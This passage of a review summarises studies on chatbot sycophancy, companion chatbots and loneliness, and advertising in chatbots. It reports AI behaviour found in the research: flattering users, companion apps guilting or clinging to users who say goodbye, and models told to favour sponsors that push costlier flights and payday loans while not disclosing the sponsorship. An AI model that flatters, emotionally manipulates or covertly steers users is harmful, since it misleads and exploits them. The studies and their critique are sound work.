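A likely explanation is that the ordinary chatbot informed people as well as flattering them. Someone who leans towards a choice has probably thought of the main reasons for it, so the few opposing points in a mostly supportive reply may be the only new ones. In one game, three people could each contribute to a shared fund. The ordinary chatbot told a participant who leaned towards giving little that holding back was tempting, but that everyone would end up with less if they all did it. This participant contributed $1.61 of $3. The more sycophantic chatbot told another participant with the same leaning that past experience was a valuable guide, and that participant gave nothing. Two conversations prove little, but across the tasks the chatbot also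 moderated people's choices less when its support was more one-sided.

The size of the effect depends partly on three tasks that offered only two options. A person who wavers at random in these tasks can only move away from their leaning, so random changes look like moderation. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced people's choices in these tasks with their stated certainty, the overall effect fell to about 0.14 standard deviations, which is still clearly different from zero.

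More moderate decisions aren't necessarily better, since a cautious person may be right to keep all their money in savings. Where a task had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. For the other tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence of a benefit is that people became more certain they had chosen what was best for them, by a similar amount. This evidence is weak, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty in these tasks even further, by 0.19 standard deviations. Yet it made people's answers no more accurate than the ordinary chatbot did, and possibly less accurate.

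### How both results can be true

The two studies compare different things. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as approving as commercial models with one that disapproved. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was about as sycophantic as commercial models, and they compared it with no chatbot and with a more sycophantic one. An ordinary chatbot could well be better than no advice and worse than honest criticism.

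The decisions also differ in what a chatbot can contribute. It can explain how a tax schedule works or what happens when everyone withholds money from a shared fund. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account and few facts to add, so more of what it offers is approval. People also have more at stake in being right about a falling-out with a friend than about how to split $3 with a stranger.

The experiment on decisions gives slight support to this explanation. Its moral tasks, such as sharing money or contributing to a common fund, are closest to the subject of the *Science* paper. In those tasks, the ordinary chatbot reduced polarisation by only 0.07 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But this result is also statistically indistinguishable from the result for the other tasks, so the experiment does not show that advice works differently in moral matters.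 Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity or ego.

Both studies found that strong flattery made people surer of themselves. Cheng and colleagues asked people how sure they were of being in the right. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result concerns what people chose, but they also asked how confident people were that the best choice lay on the side they had first favoured. After a chat with the more sycophantic version, people with opposite leanings were 0.12 standard deviations further apart in this confidence than people who hadn't chatted, although their choices were no further apart. Greater confidence could matter later even if the first decision is unaffected, since a confident person has less reason to ask anyone else.

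### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such longer-term effects in a trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical support could do harm.

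Participants with the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than the other groups did, so a company tracking ratings would have seen nothing wrong. These participants also felt more understood, increasingly so as the weeks went on, and felt better after the conversations.

But people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with others, so they seem to have felt differently about the company they had. Ibrahim and colleagues think this happened because participants compared the people in their lives with the chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the difference was only 0.13 points. By the end, these participants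 were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

The welfare measure here is satisfaction with one's social life, and the loss is small. The researchers had listed it beforehand as an exploratory outcome, so the result is less secure than one for a main outcome. They found no effect on general mood, on how understood people felt by others, or on intellectual humility (the willingness to accept that one may be wrong). The comparisons are with the neutral chatbot, so they don't show whether people would have been more satisfied without any chatbot. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the difference would grow or fade. Still, the trial found a loss outside the conversations, which a single session could not have done, even though people continued to think highly of the conversations themselves.

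### Would competition reduce the flattery?

Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to solve sycophancy, since users reward it and developers train on what users reward. They want regulators to consider requiring sycophancy tests before a model is released. Conlon and Schwardmann examined both sides of this market and found less reason to worry.

Fifty-four other models from eight companies were also given the experiment's opening messages. All of them gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. About two thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy has risen only slightly in models since 2024, and the rise could be due to chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to reach the more sycophantic version's level. These figures cover only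 a model's first reply to questions about economic decisions, so they may miss flattery that appears later in a conversation or on more personal subjects.

To measure demand, the researchers asked participants after each chat how useful and enjoyable it was, and whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a randomly chosen 1 per cent of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. With the other two studies, this makes three tests of what people prefer.

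| Study | Chatbots compared | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving or disapproving | Approving: 13% more willing to return |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or more sycophantic | Ordinary, slightly: 1.5 percentage points more wanted it again |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | Sycophantic: 54.6% chose it |

Participants in the first study preferred roughly the current level of approval to disapproval, and those in the second slightly preferred roughly the current level of sycophancy to a higher one. Demand may therefore peak near the level that companies already supply, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. If so, competition won't push companies towards more and more flattery but, as Cheng and colleagues claim, it also gives them no reason to offer less than they do now. The supply figures fit this reading too, since they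 show no clear rise or fall in sycophancy since 2024.

The evidence for a peak is still thin. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a version less sycophantic than the ordinary one, and people may want more validation about a break-up than about a tax bill. Their participants also cared about other qualities. They were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again when it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o, a difference several times larger than the one for flattery. A company could therefore make its product less sycophantic and still gain users if it also improved the product in other ways.

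Companies could also let users choose. The optional well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would include a "coach" that challenges people. In the third test in the table, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The 55 per cent who chose the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45 per cent chose the neutral or the challenging version, so there does seem to be a market for a less flattering chatbot. But it would not reach the majority who prefer approval, and nobody has shown that they need it least.

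Participants made this choice after three exchanges with each chatbot, long before any effect on their friendships could appear. A fairer test would let them use each style for several weeks before choosing. Even then, they might not choose well, since the people in the three-week trial who grew less satisfied with their friends had no obvious way of knowing that the chatbot had anything to do with it.

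## Companion chatbots: comfort now and dependence later

Someone who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel usually wants advice, and any flattery is extra. People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support, so comfort is the main product. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, has advertised that it is "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". People who talk to these chatbots do tend to feel heard, and they feel less lonely for a while.

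### Fifteen minutes of company

The evidence for this benefit comes mainly from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI companion, talk to a stranger, watch YouTube or do nothing for 15 minutes. Welfare here means how lonely people said they felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
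|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion and the stranger each reduced loneliness by about 7 points. The smaller fall among YouTube viewers could be due to chance, and people who did nothing felt lonelier. The groups are small because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 participants for failing a question that checked whether they understood the survey, but the results held when those participants were included.

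The chatbot's manner matters a good deal, and the warmth that makes a companion pleasant also does people some good. In another experiment, 1,381 people spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running GPT-4 but with different instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot that only did sums, unit conversions and grammar had no detectable effect. People also rated how far the chatbot had made them feel heard, giving the companion 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25.

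To see whether the relief lasts, the researchers had 314 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes every day for a week, while 362 others only answered the questions. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each conversation. It also declined from day to day, but about as fast in the group without a chatbot, so the companion doesn't seem to have caused that decline. On the Harvard Gazette podcast *‘Harvard Thinking’: When lonely hearts turn to AI*, De Freitas called the relief temporary. He still thinks it is worth celebrating, because other technologies haven't provided even this much, and he says the loneliest people gain the most. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, disagreed. He thought relief that is gone by morning and sends a lonely person back for more suggests an addictive technology.

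Comfort can wear off by morning without being addictive, as the comfort of a hot meal does. Epstein's worry is justified if the daily conversations deepen loneliness or replace something better, and a week is too short to detect either. Talking to another person may well be better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an experiment in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned peer did. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the people with a human partner had briefly met someone face to face beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

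### A month with ChatGPT

Two larger trials ran for about a month. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. This is the study of emotional well-being that OpenAI ran with MIT. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

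In the clearest randomised result, people with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The effects on welfare are much harder to interpret. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people with either voice were less lonely at the end of the month than people with text, and that people with personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own topics. But these differences were only 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

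Adjusting for how long people talked also weakens the results as experimental evidence. The version people received affected how long they talked, so people who talked for the same length of time to different versions may differ in other ways. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT left people more or less lonely than they would have been without it.

People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day did worse on every measure. They finished the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned them to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and therefore talk to ChatGPT more. Use was also light during the trial, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required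 minimum. Even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, by contrast, people who sent more messages had slightly larger drops in loneliness. One finding comes from comparing people just before and after a conversation, and the other from comparing them at the end of a month. Both can be true, because a person could feel better after every chat and still grow lonelier over time.

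### Liking it less and wanting it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can come to want an AI companion more while enjoying it less. Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction wanting may grow while liking declines.

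The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some of the chatbots were "relationship-seeking", meaning they expressed simulated emotions, claimed experiences of their own, confided in users and showed a personal interest in them. The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied it. Adding the pattern while the model wrote made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them more formal. The researchers added or subtracted different amounts to produce five versions to compare.

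The table shows the average for relationship-seeking versions minus the average for versions that avoided a relationship.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
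| Emotional health after a month | No clear difference |
| Social health after a month | No clear difference |

The emotional health measure combines standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being, and the social health measure combines loneliness and social connection. Participants felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this benefit shrank over the month. The loneliness experiments also found relief after each conversation but little sign that it accumulated.

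The relationship-seeking versions lost some of their advantage over the month, but this is only limited evidence that people came to like them less. Their ratings fell by only about 3 points, while ratings of the formal versions rose by slightly more. Participants still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at the end.

The evidence that wanting grew also has limits. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week with every version of the chatbot, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People can be sad to lose something that was good for them, so this needn't mean dependence. But participants also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, which makes the pattern more worrying, because one would expect the opposite in a deepening friendship.

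Kirk and colleagues also classed 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependence because they grew sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less. Each person rated their sadness only four times, once a week, so chance probably put some people in this group. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a formal one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, as users of a companion app would, about one more did for every 11.

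Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and the most relationship-seeking version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was more than halfway from neutral to the level that produced the most attachment. Training on ratings of single conversations could produce this trend without anyone intending it, because the warmer chatbots' lead in ratings was largest at the start.

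### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, paid extras and advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what happens when someone tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, 12 to 23 per cent of conversations contained a goodbye, and the share was higher among longer conversations. A goodbye is therefore a timely sign that an engaged user is about to leave.

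The researchers held 200 short chats on each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user, and said goodbye at the end of each chat. They classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something the user would miss.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
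| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4 per cent. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a clingy reply may sometimes have suited the character. The paper does not establish whether the companies instructed their chatbots to reply this way, trained them for longer conversations, or got the behaviour as a by-product of something else. Flourish, marketed as a wellness app, shows that a company can avoid this behaviour.

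The researchers then tested whether these replies work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five replies modelled on the apps' own, and people could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

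| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Extra time | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
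| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

The paper's headline result is that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the ratio is that large mainly because people who got an ordinary farewell wrote almost nothing more. The extra time was at most about a minute and a half, and participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, though an app can use the same tactic at the end of every session.

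Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a further experiment, people who got the teasing reply were more curious than those who got an ordinary farewell, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough", but others were annoyed. On Reddit, participants called the chatbot clingy and possessive, and some compared it to former partners.

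A company that noticed this resentment would have a reason to drop the needy and coercive replies, but not the teaser, which kept people in the conversation longest and made them no more eager to quit than a neutral farewell did. Complaints about ChatGPT's flattery had a similarly limited effect.

### People who say they are addicted

Some users describe their chatbot use as an addiction, which is far more serious than an extra minute and a half of conversation. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. They sorted the accounts into three types: escaping into roleplay, depending on a chatbot as a companion, and going down a "rabbit hole" of questions. All three involved what the researchers call the AI Genie, the ability to get exactly what one wants with almost no effort.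 People described conflict with the rest of their lives and relapses after trying to stop, both of which psychologists count among the signs of behavioural addiction.

Shen and colleagues also reproduce a message from 2025 in which Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared".

These accounts show that some people feel unable to stop, and suggest why. They can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for posts with words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and contented users have little reason to write such posts. They also can't establish a diagnosis, or show whether a chatbot made someone withdraw or the person was already depressed or isolated when they turned to it. Critics of the idea of chatbot addiction say there is too little evidence that it impairs people's lives, and self-selected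 posts are unlikely to persuade them.

### What happens when a company withdraws the intimacy

Replika shows the commercial appeal of attachment and one of its dangers. About half of its users have had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to a 2022 case study that De Freitas and colleagues cite. Like most companion apps, it charges for premium features. Loneliness comes up in 19.5 per cent of its app-store reviews, compared with 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviews that mention loneliness average 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the rest, so by the measures a company normally watches, lonely customers are among its most satisfied.

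When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reported reactions resembling grief, as De Freitas and colleagues recount. Their distress shows that they had come to depend on something the company could change without their consent. It doesn't settle whether the feature had been good for them, because people also grieve for harmful relationships. Someone who has confided in one companion for a year can't easily replace it, so the company can raise the price or alter the companion's character and lose fewer customers than it otherwise would. OpenAI's users faced the same problem when GPT-4o disappeared.

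OpenAI nevertheless considered selling something similar. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* quotes his argument that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to age restrictions on R-rated films.

OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026 but postponed it, then put it on indefinite hold in March. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that staff feared it would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content. Investors thought the commercial gain too small to justify the risks. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Thubron, in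 *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, adds that the company was turning towards business products and had just closed its video app, Sora. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan still had no launch date.

Concern for users therefore helped stop the plan, but dropping it also suited the company's commercial interests. The episode doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if it had expected large profits from erotica.

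OpenAI went further for teenagers in August 2026, when it launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 that isn't allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for them. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the company has admitted it can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. But a society can consistently keep alcohol from teenagers and sell it to adults, so treating the two groups differently isn't an admission by itself. Whether it is one here depends on whether adults can judge these products for themselves.

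### Should lonely adults judge for themselves?

The view behind Altman's comparison with films deserves to be taken seriously. Lonely people know better than any researcher what an evening alone is like, and for many of them the alternative to a chatbot is being alone, not seeing a friend. One finding from the loneliness experiments supports this view: people expected 15 minutes with a companion chatbot to help less than it did. If that is typical, adults who haven't tried a companion are too wary of it, and warnings could put off some of the people it would comfort. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots brought no lasting benefit, but they also did no measurable harm to the average person's health.

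People's approval of a companion chatbot is harder to trust once they have used it for a while, because it is partly a result of that use. A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, while a single conversation had no such effect. Good things can also make people want more of them, as when people who take up the piano come to want more music. But pianists can point to what they have gained, whereas the month of chatbot use produced no detectable improvement in emotional or social health.

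Respect for users' judgement is also a reason to object to some of what companion apps do. People who say goodbye have decided to leave, and most of those who kept writing said again that they were leaving. If an app tries to change their minds, the company can't defend this as respect for their freedom to choose, and critics can object without overruling a lonely adult's decision.

The largest uncertainty is how companions affect the people they could help or harm most, because the trials mostly recruited ordinary adults and paid them to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day. Even if the average effect is near zero, a companion could sustain some people and isolate others. None of the trials tested erotic conversation, so OpenAI had good reason to want research first. De Freitas would like companion apps to encourage people to go out and meet others. Researchers could test whether this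 helps by randomly giving some people who already rely on a companion a version that does so, then comparing their loneliness with that of the other users in the study several months later.

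## Advertising in chatbots, and when long-run profit protects users

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. Until then, OpenAI had earned money from it mainly through subscriptions and services for businesses, so the people who paid for answers were usually the ones who wanted them. Advertisers also pay, but they may not want the same thing as the user.

This could harm users in two ways. A sponsor could change what the chatbot recommends. And even if every answer stayed the same, advertising could reward OpenAI for longer and more frequent conversations, as it rewards social media companies for longer scrolling. The main reason for optimism is that misleading or annoying users may reduce profits in the long run, as experiments at Google and the music service Pandora suggest it does under some conditions.

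### How ChatGPT's advertisements work

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the advertisements are for logged-in adults who use the free version or Go, a cheap subscription. Go costs $8 a month in the US, according to the company's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). More expensive plans have no advertisements, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

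ChatGPT shows advertisements below its answers, in a separate block labelled as sponsored. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements they have responded to before. It keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an advertisement, but don't see anyone's conversations. OpenAI also promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you".

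Companies put advertising in chatbots because few users pay. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures of more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced at the end of August that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, though the higher rate may not last.

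These sums are small for OpenAI. The August rate was about 2.5 per cent of its total revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. That was less than a dollar a year for each of its more than a billion weekly users, compared with $96 for a year of Go. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) adds that advertising agencies were complaining only days before the announcement that they weren't seeing results. OpenAI therefore has a strong incentive to make its advertisements more effective.

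Rivals have taken different positions. Google has shown advertisements in AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries of search results, on desktop computers since May 2025. Anthropic has publicly refused to put advertisements in its chatbot, Claude. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that Anthropic made the issue a central theme of its first Super Bowl campaign. The refusal is a selling point, and Anthropic could reverse it if that changed. For now, people who dislike advertisements can use Claude instead.

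### Models told to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested what happens when a company brings sponsors into a chatbot's answers. They had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. In the system prompt, they named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favour them. One version of the prompt told the model to "prioritize displaying flights" from the sponsors, and another to "try to guide customers towards purchasing" those flights.

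The user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model could recommend a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one costing $500 to $699. For the user, the flights differed mainly in price, and the sponsored one cost about $750 more on average. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In a second test, the user had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. All the models sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time.

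In a third test, users in financial trouble needed money for expenses such as rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin. The system prompt asked the model to promote two payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60 per cent of the time.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Mentioned it without disclosing the sponsorship | Recommended a payday lender |
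|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday loan, but it was the worst of these four models at disclosing sponsorship, so a model may protect users in one way and not in another.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on two older OpenAI models and ten models that anyone can download. The OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the others in 958 out of 1,000. These counts may be somewhat too high, because they include any reply containing a phrase such as "payday loan", even as a warning. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2 per cent, but 30 replies are too few to establish such a low rate.

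They also found a simple defence for people booking flights. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 47 per cent to 1 per cent on the downloadable models, and from 53 per cent to zero on OpenAI's. This only helps users who suspect they need it. Maier and colleagues also don't expect comparison shopping to solve the problem of harmful products such as payday loans.

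### Richer and poorer users

Wu and colleagues also varied how well off the user seemed. The models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to users with jobs such as neurosurgeon or senior attorney, and 49 per cent to users in less privileged circumstances, such as warehouse workers and single parents. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the largest gaps, at 57 percentage points in the main results, although the figures in the paper's introduction imply 47.

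The two groups also had different reasons for travelling. The richer users were mostly going on holiday or visiting friends, while the poorer ones were mostly dealing with an urgent problem, which could explain part of the gap. But when the researchers told the models how much money the user had, most models again favoured the cheaper flight more often for users with less money. The loan test didn't compare richer and poorer users.

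An unnecessary $750 expense harms a neurosurgeon less than it harms a warehouse worker, so the usual pattern is better than the reverse, but the neurosurgeon still gets nothing for the money. Ryan Liu, one of the researchers, told Yashee of the Indian Express that he didn't want everyone pretending to be very poor to get better deals from a chatbot.

### What this means for products people use

These experiments show what models do when someone tells them to favour a sponsor. They aren't evidence that ChatGPT favours sponsors, because OpenAI says it keeps advertising separate from ChatGPT's answers. They are more relevant to travel sites and shops that build assistants on these models. One sentence in the system prompt, which customers can't see, was enough to change the advice.

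A website that wants to protect its customers can't always do so by adding an instruction to the model's prompt. When the researchers told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often over 90 per cent of the time. Developers have since released newer models, which could behave better or worse, so a company would need to test the model it uses.

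Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT. Researchers could ask the same shopping questions from many free accounts, some with advertisements on and some with them off, and compare which brands ChatGPT recommends. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be less informative, because the two may use different models.

### Advertisements that people don't notice

A company might be tempted to mix advertisements into a chatbot's answers because people seem to like the result. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues asked 179 people to do everyday online tasks with one of three chatbots. One had no advertisements, one worked unlabelled advertisements into its answers, and one worked in labelled advertisements. The researchers write in Fast Company Middle East that participants didn't know the experiment was about advertising.

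Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated answers containing unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative, so their ratings in the moment conflicted with what they preferred on reflection. With about 60 people per chatbot, the experiment was too small to estimate precisely how large the effect would be among the public, and it doesn't show whether anyone bought something they regretted.

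OpenAI's separate, labelled ad blocks avoid this problem for now. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places them at the "obvious" end of a range, with commercial content embedded in the answer at the other end. But in August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. This could mean something harmless, such as letting someone ask a shop about delivery times, but it could also make advertisements harder to distinguish from advice.

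### Does advertising reward longer conversations?

CMOtech reports that OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. But employees had a target for daily users in October 2025, and every visit is now a chance to show an advertisement.

ChatGPT's advertising revenue depends less directly on how long people use it than Instagram's does. Asianet Newsable cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that about 26 per cent of ChatGPT's answers carry advertisements, and says that they appear when the user seems to want to buy something. Two minutes choosing a mattress may therefore bring in more than an hour confiding in ChatGPT about depression, a topic that OpenAI keeps free of advertisements. But someone who confides in ChatGPT every evening is probably also more likely to ask it which mattress to buy.

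Each answer also costs money to compute. Suppose an answer costs OpenAI 1 cent and advertisements bring in an average of half a cent per answer. OpenAI then loses half a cent on every extra message, so it would do better if free users kept their conversations short. If more effective advertisements raised the average to 2 cents, OpenAI would make a profit of 1 cent on every extra message. These numbers are invented, but they show that the incentive to prolong conversations, even if it is absent today, could appear as advertising becomes more lucrative or computing gets cheaper.

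### Why Google halved its mobile advertisements

The best evidence that a company can profit from restraint comes from Google's search engine. A search page can usually earn more today by showing more advertisements. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied how this affects what users do later. When people click on advertisements and find them useless, they learn to ignore advertisements, including good ones, an effect the researchers call "ads blindness". Better advertisements can have the opposite effect, "ads sightedness".

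Suppose a page shows two good advertisements. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being clicked, and a click earns $1, so the page earns 10 cents per search. Adding two weaker advertisements, each with a 2 per cent chance of a click, raises this to 14 cents. A short A/B test would show a 40 per cent gain. But if users gradually learn to click on all the advertisements 30 per cent less often, revenue falls to 9.8 cents, below the original 10 cents.

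To measure what users had learned, the researchers had to separate it from the effect of the advertisements currently on the page. One of their methods works as follows:

1. Show a randomly chosen group more advertisements than usual for several weeks.
2. Then show this group and a comparison group the same advertisements.
3. Compare how often the two groups click.

Because both groups now see the same thing, any remaining difference must come from what they learned earlier.

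After experiments of this kind on mobile phones in 2013, Google halved the number of advertisements on mobile searches. Hohnhold and colleagues report large improvements in measures of user experience. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the paper, says that showing fewer advertisements earned Google less in the short term but more in the long term. Google put users' interests ahead of short-term clicks without a new law or a public scandal, because its own data showed that pursuing those clicks cost it money in the long term.

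Google's users, however, were unusually able to protect themselves. They could judge an advertisement within seconds of clicking on it, and they could punish bad ones by no longer clicking, without giving up the search engine. Advertisements that people can't distinguish from a chatbot's answer, like those in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, would remove this protection. Someone who overpays for a flight on a chatbot's advice may never find out, and someone who falls into debt after taking a payday loan it recommended may blame the lender or themselves instead of the chatbot.

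More advertisements aren't always worse for users either. In another experiment on a search engine, Sahni and Zhang found that people who saw more advertisements were more satisfied with the results. Some people who search for a plumber want to see plumbers' advertisements.

### Pandora's 21-month experiment

Advertisements on internet radio are harder to ignore because they interrupt the music. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly divided almost 35 million Pandora listeners into nine groups that heard different numbers of advertisements. The group with the most advertisements heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Each listener stayed in the same group for 21 months.

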